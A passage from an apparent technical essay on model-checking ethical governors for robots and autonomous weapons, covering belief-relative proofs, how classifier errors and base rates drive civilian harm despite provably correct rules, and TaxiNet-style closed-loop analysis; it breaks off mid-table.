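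They verified the engine in isolation first-hand, with no map and no real actions behind it. The test program offered four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, and predicted any combination of four outcomes for each: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That gives 16 combinations per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 altogether. AJPF explored them all and proved, among other things:

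always (if the engine selects a₁ and predicts that a₁ leaves a human in the hole, it predicts the same for a₂, a₃ and a₄)

So the engine never selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole if it predicts that another action would not.

The researchers also put the engine in a small world, a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two "humans" start in a column along one side. At each time step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot can prevent a fall if it can reach the human in danger.

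AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because in some runs they do. The researchers therefore proved the narrower property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never afterwards believes that the human has fallen in. They then exported the model to PRISM, which calculated that human 1 never falls in and that human 2 falls in with probability 0.71875.

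How can human 2 die in almost 72% of runs if the engine always makes the best choice? The answer is in the robot's first move:

1. At the start, neither human is next to the hole, so the engine predicts no harm to them from any safe move. These moves tie.
2. The robot breaks the tie by distance to its goal and goes to the far corner.
3. Human 2 moves to a square beside the hole. The engine now predicts a fall.
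4. The hole lies between the robot and human 2. Any straight path to the human would take the robot through the hole first.
5. None of the robot's actions can save human 2, so the engine selects one that fails to save him. Human 2's next step takes him into the hole.

The theorem about the four actions holds at step 5, because every alternative is just as bad for human 2, and at step 2, because no action looked bad yet. It only requires the robot to choose the best action available at a given moment, even if none is good. The narrower theorem about the grid also holds, because human 2 falls only when the robot has no safe path to him.

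The engine's beliefs about the danger are correct but come too late, because it checks only one action ahead and cannot predict that a harmless move will leave it with only harmful ones. Dennis and colleagues say that the result would have been different if the robot had broken ties at random. The program did not satisfy the requirement that mattered to human 2, "no human ever falls into the hole".

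Winfield and others had earlier tested a physical version with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans. With one "human", the robot kept it from falling into the hole every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the grid, at least one human survives in every run and both survive in 28%. The two sets of figures cannot be used to check each other because the setups differed. The physical "humans" moved steadily towards the hole, small differences in timing determined which ones the robot could reach, and the robot could not cross the arena in a single step. Its software also added up weighted scores for safety and progress instead of filtering actions by priority.

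### A walking robot with a verified ethical layer

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues brought the proof closer to a physical machine. They used two small humanoid NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One played a human and walked slowly towards either a dangerous object, A, or a safe one, B. The other had an extra software layer that simulated its possible tasks and chose among them using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These laws require a robot to keep humans from harm, obey humans and protect itself, in that order of priority. The researchers chose the laws because they are simple and well known, not as a recommendation.

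Unlike Arkin's governor, which can only permit, change or block what other software proposes, this layer also generates actions of its own. If it predicts that the "human" is walking into danger, it proposes three points where the robot could step in the way. In the experiments, the robot avoided location A when left to itself and walked there when ordered to. To intercept the "human", it abandoned both its own goal and a direct order. Its predictions of walking times were inaccurate, but it recalculated about once a second and still arrived in time. The paper describes one demonstration trial for each of five experiments and calls it representative of several trials.

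The proof covers only the part of the layer that compares the tasks. Software translated that part from Python into a form that AJPF can check, which avoids errors from translating it by hand. With two tasks, AJPF proved one property for each law in under a minute, using 1,192 states. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. They then added assumptions, such as that task 1 is safer than task 3 if task 1 is safer than task 2 and task 2 is safer than task 3. This reduced the search to 1,708,076 states, and each proof took between 64 and 76 hours.

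Without the assumptions, the robot might also do nothing, because the test program can supply circular comparisons in which no task is best, and the software then selects none. The researchers argue informally that real distances cannot produce such a circle. They also argue that checking three tasks is enough because the layer adds three, but in the experiments the robot compared up to five: A, B and the three interception points. A short mathematical argument could probably extend the result to five, since the software compares tasks in pairs, but the model checker did not verify that case.

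The printed formula for the first law also swaps the two tasks, so it would forbid the robot to choose the task that is safer for the human. The accompanying English is correct. The researchers presumably checked the right formula, since a checker would have rejected the printed one. Even so, anyone relying on such a proof would need to read the exact formula that went into the checker.

### A governor that learned from sentences

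Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, propose a governor for robot arms that replaces most of the explicit rules with a learned classifier. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Given a description of the arm's next task, the model outputs a probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

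R = 0.6p + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

Here the uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely label, and the variance measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If R is below a threshold τ, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose.

The paper, from March 2026, lists "formal compliance conditions" among its contributions but contains no theorem or proof. Some facts about the formula are easy to prove. R cannot exceed 0.7, so a higher threshold would never stop the arm. Because there are only two labels, R always rises with p, so comparing R with τ amounts to setting a single cut-off for p. Neither fact proves that an unsafe task gets a high p.

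The paper offers only measurements on that question. The classifier correctly labelled 1,173 acceptable and 866 unacceptable descriptions, an accuracy of about 73%. It raised 324 false alarms and missed 419 unacceptable descriptions, about a third of the unacceptable total, which is a lot for what the paper calls a conservative safety filter. During training, its error grew on new examples while shrinking on the training examples, a sign that it was memorising the training examples. The robot-arm tests were simulations based on written task descriptions, so a description such as "put the knife on the table" would get the same score whether or not someone's hand was in the way.

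### Rules of engagement in armed systems

All the proofs so far concern civilian aircraft or laboratory robots, and Arkin's group published none for its prototype. Four searches in December 2026, two of a preprint server and two of the wider web, found no published case of model checking rules of engagement in an armed system. Such work may still exist, since four searches could have missed it and an army or arms manufacturer might well keep it secret.

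The proof closest to a rule of engagement concerns an unarmed vehicle. *GRAVITAS* (2019) describes planning software for an underwater survey vehicle and uses model checking to prove that, in one example, the software never generates a plan in which the vehicle hits an obstacle, runs out of battery during the mission, or surfaces within three distance units of a hostile vessel. The last property resembles the ban on attacks near a clinic, although it protects the vehicle rather than the people nearby.

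On the military side, the closest work is the Naval Postgraduate School group's checking of mission orders before launch. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2017) compares these checks to the review of orders by people in the chain of command, and slides from the school present the approach as a safeguard for robots that might use lethal force. But the checks examine the order, not the program that carries it out. Even when an order is complete and consistent, the program can still fire after a surrender, as the toy agent did.

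The legal clauses of Blycha and colleagues would put ROE into software without such a proof. So would *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), which gives a language model ten plain-English ROE for a checkpoint. One forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and another requires defensive monitoring if the intent is ambiguous. A second language model evaluates whether the first has complied. It can catch some violations, but it evaluates only one output at a time and may itself be wrong. An engineer could translate several of the ten rules into temporal logic, with "hostile intent is confirmed" as another true-or-false input, and check a conventional decision layer against them.

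## What the proof says when the agent's beliefs may be false

AJPF proved that a simulated aircraft never taxis unless it believes it has clearance, but not that the control tower had given clearance. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this limit in *Verifying autonomous systems*. They would ask first whether the agent makes only correct choices given what it believes, and then how accurate and reliable its beliefs are, rather than asking whether the autonomous system is correct. They use model checking for the choices and leave the accuracy of the beliefs to other methods. This gives a belief-relative guarantee, which is a proof that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, whether or not they are true. Dennis and Fisher later developed the approach at book length in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*.

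### The "never knowingly" argument

An ordinary safety requirement has the form "always ¬bad", meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

always B ¬bad

which requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. Fisher, Dennis and Webster add a formula about intentions:

B (g → eventually bad) → ¬I g

If the agent believes that achieving g will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend g. (AJPF cannot check this formula as written, because "eventually" is inside the belief operator.)

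Dennis and colleagues paraphrase their formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is weaker than the formula. A landmine has no beliefs, so it never believes that it is about to kill a child. It satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula. A requirement for a weapon therefore has to require a belief, as "fire only if you believe the target is a combatant" does.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue for checking an agent's choices against its beliefs partly because nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. Dennis and colleagues add that a detailed model contains many assumptions that even its builders may overlook. If the checker instead tries every combination of perceptions, the result holds no matter what information the agent receives.

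The other reason is that we judge people in a similar way. We call someone's behaviour safe if they took account of all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they thought possible. Safety analyses of ordinary aircraft usually assume that a properly informed pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely go further. Engineers can check whether a software agent will try to do the same. They can also distinguish an agent that knew of the danger and went ahead from one that caused harm because its beliefs were inaccurate, which Fisher, Dennis and Webster call "innocent".

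The practical reason is convincing, at least for starting with the agent. The comparison with people is weaker, because we also judge people on how they formed their beliefs. A soldier who fires at a distant figure without raising the binoculars around his neck may sincerely believe it is an enemy, but few of us would call him blameless, however the law treats honest mistakes. The standard that Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe partly covers this, since it mentions competence and all the available information. But in a weapon with a decision layer, the classifier does most of the looking, and the proof does not cover the classifier.

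### Two premises and a surveyor

An ethical governor "is essentially a rational agent", as Michael Fisher puts it in his 2015 talk *Verifiable Autonomy*, so engineers can verify it in the same way. For the repaired toy agent, the argument from the proof to the battlefield goes like this:

1. Premise 1, which the model checker proved: always (A fire → B combatant)
2. Premise 2, which the engineers assume: always (B combatant → combatant)
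3. Conclusion: always (A fire → combatant)

By premise 1, whenever the agent fires, it believes that the target is a combatant. By premise 2, the target is then a combatant. This reasoning is valid, so whether the proof is sound depends on whether the premises are true.

Dennis and colleagues use the same pattern for a robot that searches a 3 by 3 grid for someone trapped by an earthquake. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. The researchers then added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is in the human's square, it believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there, and the human does not move. From the AJPF result and these assumptions, a theorem prover derived that the robot eventually finds the human. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the robot and a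 moving human might never be in the same square at the same time. If the sensors miss someone under the rubble, the robot may leave that person behind. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say that this would not make the system incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had; by the same reasoning, a drone that kills a civilian may have worked correctly.

Suppose a land surveyor is carrying a tripod on his shoulder and the classifier labels him a combatant with a score of 0.95. The other five inputs are favourable and stay that way, and the agent fires.

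| Statement | At the moment of firing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: if it fires, it believes "combatant" | It fires, and it believes "combatant" | Holds |
| Premise 2: if it believes "combatant", the target is a combatant | It believes "combatant", and the target is a surveyor | Fails |
| Conclusion: if it fires, the target is a combatant | It fires, and the target is a surveyor | Fails |

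The model checker had already explored this run and found no violation. The toy agent has an input for the classifier's label but none for who the man is, so the check treats the surveyor and an enemy soldier as the same case.

An engineer could make the checker find the surveyor's case by adding a variable for the target's true status to the simulated environment, letting it vary independently of the label, and requiring that the agent fire only when the true status is "combatant". But because the agent receives only the label, no change to its rules would satisfy this requirement except forbidding it to fire at all. The engineer could get a proof by making the simulated label always match the true status, but that assumes premise 2 again. The agent cannot check this premise during the mission either. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) notes that such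 a system has no access to the ground truth and merely treats some of its beliefs as knowledge.

The full rule needs a separate assumption for each of its six inputs. For "combatant", "in_zone" and "authorised", the belief has to imply the fact. For "surrendered", "near_medical" and "civilian_near", the fact has to imply the belief, because the danger is that the drone fails to detect a fact, such as a surrender. Some of these assumptions are much easier to defend than others. For example, a log of signed messages is good evidence of authorisation, but nothing comparable exists for surrender.

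The assumptions are also easy to satisfy with a useless classifier. If it never outputs "combatant", premise 2 is always true and the drone never fires.

Taken literally, premise 2 is almost certainly false of any real classifier of people, since a single mistaken label at any time refutes it. The conclusion might still be true by luck, for instance if every mistake happened while the drone had no authority to fire, but the argument would no longer support it. Engineers can weaken the premise instead. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes methods that bound perception error statistically and carry that bound into the proof, so the conclusion holds with high confidence rather than always.

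Accurate beliefs don't guarantee a good outcome either. In the grid with the hole, the robot was right about the danger, but human 2 still fell in with probability 0.71875.

### What premise 1 is worth by itself

A proof of premise 1 rules out one kind of fault completely, as long as the model includes the relevant inputs. The original toy agent fired even though it believed the soldier had surrendered, so a perfect classifier would not have saved him. A weapon that fails premise 1 is therefore dangerous however good its perception is, and this alone seems enough to justify the few minutes or hours of checking.

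The search can also expose conflicts between rules, as with the aircraft that must turn left near an aerodrome and right to avoid a collision. It can expose conflicts between an agent's own goals too. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a satellite that a leaking fuel line had knocked off its path. If it was ordered to a new position while recovering, it could try to move to two places at once. They found this and other bugs when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite would eventually return to its path.

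Tests tend to miss such faults because a leak and a badly timed message rarely coincide. If three unusual events each happen in one mission in 100, independently of one another, all three coincide in one mission in a million. No army will fly a million test missions, but the checker examines that combination like any other. It also covers combinations that arise only because a sensor is broken or a classifier is wrong. For the same reason, premise 1 still holds if the army installs a better classifier that delivers the same kinds of labels. The engineers then have to reconsider premise 2 but can keep the proof.

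Fisher, Dennis and Webster also expect the distinction between choices and beliefs to help in assigning blame. After the surveyor's death, investigators who trusted the proof could go straight to the classifier. The proof would help less if the drone had recorded its beliefs when it fired, because investigators could read in the log that it believed the surveyor was a combatant and see from this that it had followed the rule. The proof would help more if the log were lost. Showing that the agent followed the rule also doesn't settle who was responsible, since people chose the threshold, the training examples and where the drone would fly.

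An agent's rules can also cause its false beliefs. The simulated aircraft had a false belief about its fuel level because the agent's program did not delete an old reading, which had been correct when the sensors reported it. Part of premise 2 therefore also concerns the decision layer, and a model checker can examine that part.

### Sharkey's objection

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey thinks Arkin's governor leaves out the hard part of distinction. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has developed yet. He writes that it cannot by itself tell a granny in a wheelchair from a tank. He argues that robots lack three things they would need for distinction: adequate sensing, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, and the common sense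 to understand what is happening on a battlefield.

Sharkey was writing about Arkin's prototype, but his objection also applies to model checking, since all three gaps fall under premise 2. He gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, compares the signal with a database, and dives on the radar if it is not a friendly one. Engineers might well prove that the Harpy never dives unless it has classified the radar as hostile, and the classification might be right every time. But according to Sharkey, the weapon cannot detect whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

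Part of the objection is out of date. In 2012, Sharkey thought machines might achieve some limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within the next fifty years, and software did so far sooner. But better cameras do not solve the problem of the missing definition of "civilian", because that difficulty is in the law.

The boundary between the agent and the rest of the system determines how much of the problem premise 1 covers. In an extreme design, the agent has a single input, "lawful_target", and a single rule, to fire only if it believes that input. The proof would be quick but almost worthless, because the classifier would have to make every legal judgment. Designers have a reason to move in this direction. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher says the intention is to keep the agent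 as small as possible, since verifying a very large one is likely to be infeasible.

They could instead replace "combatant" with inputs such as "wears enemy uniform", "carries a rifle" and "has raised both hands", plus a rule that combines them. Engineers can test a detector for raised hands more easily than a detector for legal status, and a lawyer can read the rule. The rule may still be wrong about who is a combatant, since a hunter carries a rifle and some fighters wear no uniform. But people could then see and debate part of the problem, which is a modest gain.

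### Labels, beliefs and the word "verified"

Fisher, Dennis and Webster favour rational agents because such an agent has explicit reasons for its choices and should be able to explain them. The toy agent has only two reasons to give. It fired because it believed that the surveyor was a combatant, and it believed that because a score of 0.95 exceeded a threshold of 0.90. A soldier might have answered that the man had a long weapon on his shoulder, and a comrade with better eyes could have pointed out that it was a tripod.

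This does not affect the deduction, since premise 2 requires the label to be true but does not require anyone to give reasons for it. People cannot fully explain how they recognise a friend's face either, and we trust them because they are nearly always right. But reasons let others catch a mistake before the shot, and without them the comparison between the agent and a conscientious person is much weaker. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a position paper that Fisher and Matthias also signed, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) write that the black-box nature of learned software probably makes it unsuitable for critical systems, even if engineers use it only in the low-level parts. Two of the researchers behind the "never knowingly" argument have therefore warned about the component that would supply a weapon's beliefs.

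People may also hear "verified" and trust the whole weapon. Sharkey borrows the AI researcher Drew McDermott's term "wishful mnemonics" for names that describe what programmers hope a program does. For example, a routine called UNDERSTAND may not understand anything. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. Sharkey applies this test to the number that Arkin's group calls guilt, and suggests the more neutral name "weapons disabler".

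The test works on proofs as well. Rename the input "combatant" throughout the toy agent and its requirement, and premise 1 becomes

always (A fire → B G0034)

The model checker proves this just as easily, because the names don't affect the search. Any connection between G0034 and combatants comes from premise 2. The same doubt applies to "believes", which in AJPF means only that a statement is in the agent's stored list or follows from it.

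Charisi and colleagues warn that customers may place "an unwarranted level of trust" in a technology even when the manufacturer supplies adequate disclaimers. The warning is plausible, but neither they nor Sharkey tested whether the word "verified" has that effect on officers or buyers. A manufacturer could easily reduce the risk by stating exactly what the engineers proved. "Never fires unless the classifier's score for 'combatant' is at least 0.90" is harder to misread than "verified to attack only combatants". Dennis and colleagues would presumably approve, since one of their aims is to make assumptions about the world as explicit as possible to the people who rely on a proof.

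### Arkin's reply

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, accepts that the problem of perception is unsolved. The "profound technological challenges" he lists include telling targets apart in the field and recognising people who are out of the fight. But he argues that using even an imperfect robot would save civilian lives if it eventually complied with the law of war better than soldiers do, without doing its mission worse. He thinks this is attainable, "but not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow, well-defined situations.

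Besides better sensors and faster processing, Arkin gives other reasons why machines may do better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is uncertain. It also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a likely factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He repeats most of these points in his 2017 chapter for UNODA.

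The argument about self-protection is the most persuasive because it depends on how people design and use the robot, not on future advances in sensing. The argument about scenario fulfilment is weaker. A classifier has no fear, but it may still label the surveyor a soldier if nearly everyone carrying a long object in its training pictures was one.

Arkin also lists causes of war crimes, such as revenge, dehumanisation of the enemy and pleasure in killing. In many of these crimes, the soldier knows that the victim is a civilian and shoots anyway, which violates something like premise 1. An agent with lawful rules and a proof that it follows them would not do this, so the proof directly supports Arkin's case here. It does not support his case about honest mistakes, which depends on measurements of perception.

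For those measurements, soldiers and the machine would have to judge the same scenes, and the testers would have to know who was really a combatant. The scenes would need to include surveyors with tripods, wounded and surrendering soldiers, fighters in civilian clothes, and enemies trying to fool the classifier. The soldiers should be free to do what they would do in the field, such as wait, shout a warning or ask someone with a better view. The testers would also have to count missed combatants, because a machine can keep civilian deaths low by rarely firing.

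The test also needs many scenes. Suppose soldiers wrongly judge a civilian to be a combatant once in 1,000 cases. The machine would have to judge about 3,000 independent civilian cases without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it does better (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). It would need more cases if it made any mistakes. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. Testers might also disagree about the right answer for some people, such as the civilian carrying weapons out of a base.

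Such evidence is much easier to get for some targets than for others. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks existing systems are well able to tell a tank from civilian cars and trucks. He adds that in submarine warfare or attacks on air defences, the only possible targets may be military. Premise 2 would then be nearly true because of where the weapon operates, even with a mediocre classifier. But he thinks robots may be unable to tell insurgents in a city from civilians for many years. Given this uncertainty, Arkin himself supports a moratorium until these weapons have demonstrated adequate distinction, and he writes that existing law forbids their use before then. Sharkey wants to ban even their development, partly because a robot that can already find people would be easy to arm.

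## How classifier errors pass through correct rules

Suppose that a model checker has proved that a drone fires only if its classifier labels the target a combatant, and that testers have measured how often the classifier is wrong. How many of the drone's strikes will hit civilians depends on those error rates and on how many combatants there are to find, which a proof about the rules cannot establish.

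### From error rates to strikes on civilians

Testers usually record a classifier's performance in a confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to objects of each true kind. When the only kinds are combatants and civilians, two rates describe its performance. The true-positive rate, t, is the share of combatants that the classifier labels "combatant". The false-positive rate, f, is the share of civilians that it labels "combatant". The base rate, π, is the share of people present who are combatants, so it depends on the scene rather than the classifier.

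Assume that the drone engages everyone it believes to be a combatant and nobody else. In a scene with N people:

1. There are πN combatants and (1 − π)N civilians.
2. The classifier labels tπN of the combatants correctly, and the drone engages them.
3. The classifier also labels f(1 − π)N of the civilians "combatant", and the drone engages them too.
4. Dividing the civilians it engages by everyone it engages gives the civilian share. N cancels out:

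civilian share = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + tπ]

Here are the average results for 1,000 people. All the figures are illustrative, and none describes a real weapon.

| Combatants among 1,000 people | t | f | Strikes on combatants | Strikes on civilians | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |
| 5 | 95% | 2% | 4.75 | 19.9 | 81% |
| 50 | 80% | 0.2% | 40 | 1.9 | 4.5% |
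| 5 | 80% | 0.2% | 4 | 1.99 | 33% |

With 5 combatants and f at 2%, the classifier labels about 98% of the people correctly, yet four out of five people the drone attacks are civilians. The drone attacks almost the same number of civilians as in the scene with 50 combatants, but there are far fewer combatants for it to find.

The lower two rows show a stricter threshold, at which the drone misses 20% of the combatants instead of 5% but attacks a tenth as many civilians. This is better if the aim is to protect civilians, but when combatants are rare, a third of the strikes still target civilians. To bring that share down to 1% with 5 combatants and t at 95%, f would have to be about 0.005%, or one civilian in 21,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 62,000 independent civilian cases without a mistake.

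Like the shot at the surveyor, none of these strikes violates the rule.

### What the proof can bound

The proof still limits the damage. If the drone fires only when it believes the target is a combatant, then whenever it fires at a civilian, it must wrongly believe that this civilian is a combatant. An event cannot be more probable than another event that always accompanies it, so

P(fires and target is a civilian) ≤ P(believes "combatant" and target is a civilian)

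This inequality is the probabilistic version of the two-premise deduction. For one person whom the drone looks at once, the right-hand side is f(1 − π), which is 1.9% in the scene with 50 combatants when f is 2%. The inequality doesn't depend on the drone's other inputs or on whether its errors are independent, but it does depend on the proof. The faulty toy agent could fire at someone it no longer believed to be a combatant, so measuring its classifier alone would not have given this limit.

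But the inequality limits only how often the drone attacks civilians. Other rules can reduce that number and still raise the civilian share of its attacks. In the scene with 50 combatants, the drone classifies 66.5 people as combatants, 19 of whom are civilians. If attacks near the clinic are also banned, and most of the enemy soldiers have taken cover there, the ban blocks attacks on 40 of the 47.5 real combatants but on only 4 of the 19 civilians. The drone then attacks 7.5 combatants and 15 civilians, so the civilian share rises from 29% to 67%, although fewer civilians come under attack.

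This would be a poor argument against the ban, which protected four civilians and the clinic. But it shows why the classifier's error rate over all its "combatant" labels can differ from the error rate of the weapon's strikes. The rules select which labels lead to a strike, and the selected labels are not necessarily more accurate than the rest.

### When a missing label gives permission

For rules that protect places, the dangerous mistake is a miss rather than the false alarm discussed so far, because the prohibition never applies to a clinic the software has not recognised.

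Suppose that 100 enemy trucks stop near clinics, and that the software relies only on a classifier to detect clinics. At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier finds 95 of the clinics, and the drone may attack 5 trucks that the ROE protect. At a threshold of 0.90, it finds only 70, and the drone may attack 30. These figures are also illustrative. The formula "always (fire → ¬B near_medical)" holds in both cases.

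Raising every threshold in the system would therefore make the drone hold its fire more often when a person might be a soldier, but less often when a nearby building might be a hospital. The certainty threshold in Arkin's design applies to the target, where raising it does reduce wrong strikes. Evidence for a prohibition should count at a much lower score.

If that threshold is lowered, the drone will mistake some warehouses for clinics and spare trucks it could lawfully attack. The enemy can exploit this by painting red crosses on warehouses, which is illegal but may work. How low to set the threshold is a military and legal choice that model checking cannot settle, because the rule is the same at every threshold.

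### Looking again

A drone with a video camera can look more than once before it fires. Suppose that it must get the label "combatant" in three frames in a row. If f is 2% and the errors are independent, the chance that a civilian gets the label three times is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008, or 0.0008%

In the scene with 50 combatants, the drone would attack fewer than 0.01 civilians on average, and t would fall only from 95% to about 86%. But if the errors are fully correlated, so that whatever fools the classifier in one frame also fools it in the next two, f stays at 2% and the extra frames provide no benefit.

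Consecutive frames are likely to be closer to the second case, because the tripod is still on the surveyor's shoulder a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose that 1% of civilians carry something that the classifier always mistakes for a weapon, and that it mislabels the others at random in 1.01% of frames. The overall error rate in a single frame is again 2%. Requiring three frames to agree reduces it to just over 1%, and requiring a hundred would not bring it below 1%. Almost all the civilians still at risk are those carrying objects like the tripod, and they stay at risk until the drone sees them from a different angle or receives information about them from another source.

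Repeated looks can also raise the chance of firing on a civilian. If the drone watches a civilian for 50 frames and fires the first time it gets the label "combatant", independent errors give a 64% chance that it fires (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). With fully correlated errors the chance would remain at 2%. Independence therefore reduces the risk when all the frames have to agree but increases it when any one of them is enough. The repaired toy agent is between these two cases, because it needs a favourable label only in the cycle when it records permission and in the cycle when it fires, and it can wait any number of cycles for each.

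The same reasoning applies to different classifiers. The drone attacks a civilian beside a clinic only if it mistakes the civilian for a combatant *and* fails to detect the clinic. If those errors have probabilities of 2% and 5% and are independent, the chance of both is 0.1%. But smoke over the village could cause both errors, and then multiplying their probabilities would far underestimate the chance of both.

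### Putting the confusion matrix into a model checker

The formula above is enough for one decision about one person. But a weapon or vehicle makes many decisions in succession, and a wrong label at one moment can affect what it detects and does at the next. Engineers can calculate the combined effect with a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM. In the checks of BDI agents, the stand-in for the sensors delivered every combination of perceptions, however unlikely. In a probabilistic check, it delivers each label at the rate given in the confusion matrix. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.

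*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) does this for a simulated car. The road is a row of 65 cells, with a pavement beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is on the pavement, and must not stop if the pavement is empty or has only an object on it. At every step, the classifier labels the pavement "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the controller treats the label as true. Software generated the controller for pedestrians from the temporal-logic formulas, so it is correct as long as the labels are.

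In the confusion matrix for this example, a real pedestrian gets the label "pedestrian" 10 times in 15, "object" 2 times and "empty" 3 times. A car that starts at its top speed of ten cells per step has to slow down at every step to stop in time. The labels "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down, but "empty" does not. It therefore stops for the pedestrian only if none of the first nine labels is "empty" and the last one is "pedestrian":

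(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

A car with a provably correct controller fails to stop for the pedestrian in 91% of runs. The paper prints the probability of stopping as 0.895, but this must be a misplaced decimal point for 0.0895, because even a car limited to one cell per step, which needs only one correct label, stops in only 67% of runs. The confusion matrix is invented and much worse than a good classifier's would be, but the way the errors build up is realistic.

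The calculation draws a new label at each step, as if the errors were independent. If the classifier instead repeated its first label throughout, the fast car would stop in 67% of runs rather than 9%, with the same matrix and controller. The matrix does not show how errors at different steps are related.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's balance between missed pedestrians and false alarms. When the classifier missed fewer pedestrians, the car was more likely to stop for a real one but more likely to stop for an object or an empty pavement too. They conclude that engineers cannot satisfy all the requirements by minimizing either kind of error alone. A drone that must attack enemy trucks and spare civilian ones would face the same trade-off.

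Their results hold for a given true state, for instance that a pedestrian is present. They note that an overall probability also requires the distribution of the true states, which is the base rate. Their measure of "precision", the reliability of a positive label, omits the base rate because it compares the true-positive rate directly with the false-positive rate. With t at 95% and f at 2%, this measure would be 98%, but in the scene with 5 combatants among 1,000 people, only 19% of the people labelled "combatant" are combatants.

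### A network that steers aircraft

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to a real neural network. TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system, estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway and which way it is pointing. An ordinary controller then steers. The researchers needed no access to the network's internals, only its answers on 11,108 images for which they knew the correct ones. These are its answers about heading:

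| True heading | Answer "straight" | Answer "left" | Answer "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the position. Together with the printed rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement, the tables make it possible to follow a failure by hand:

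1. The aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The network gets the position right (probability 0.842) but reports that the aircraft is pointing left (0.304). The controller turns right, as it should if the report is true.
2. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. The network reports that it is on the line (0.339) and pointing left (0.107). The controller turns right again, and the aircraft exceeds the permitted angle of 35 degrees.

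The probability of this path is 0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107, or about 0.9%. The controller followed its rules at both steps. PRISM adds up all the paths that lead to a failure, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

The table gives a probability of zero for the answer "right" when the aircraft is pointing left, because this mistake never occurred in 2,101 images. PRISM therefore treats the mistake as impossible and leaves out every path that contains it. But 2,101 images without the mistake show only that its true rate is probably below 0.14%. If the classifier happened not to label any child "combatant" in a drone's test images, a model built in the same way would contain no run in which the drone shoots a child.

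To allow for limited data, Păsăreanu and colleagues also used a tool that calculates a confidence interval for the probability of failure instead of a single figure. It could not handle more than four steps within two hours, and it too left out the transitions that never occurred in the data.

Several of the same researchers had first explored this use of confusion matrices in DeepDECS, a method that Calinescu and colleagues published in 2022. DeepDECS was meant to generate a controller, not just check one. Given the network's error rates, software can look for control rules that are safe enough despite those errors. For a weapon, the rules could be chosen for their effect on real people, whereas the requirement on the toy agent concerned only its own beliefs. The result would still depend on the error rates being right.

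### When the battlefield differs from the test data

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images does not change over time and that the test images are independent samples from it. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show how much the first assumption matters. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

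They then made a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps. The aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight with a probability of at least 90%, and the figures are for the worst starting distribution that fits this description:

| Light in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
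|---|---|
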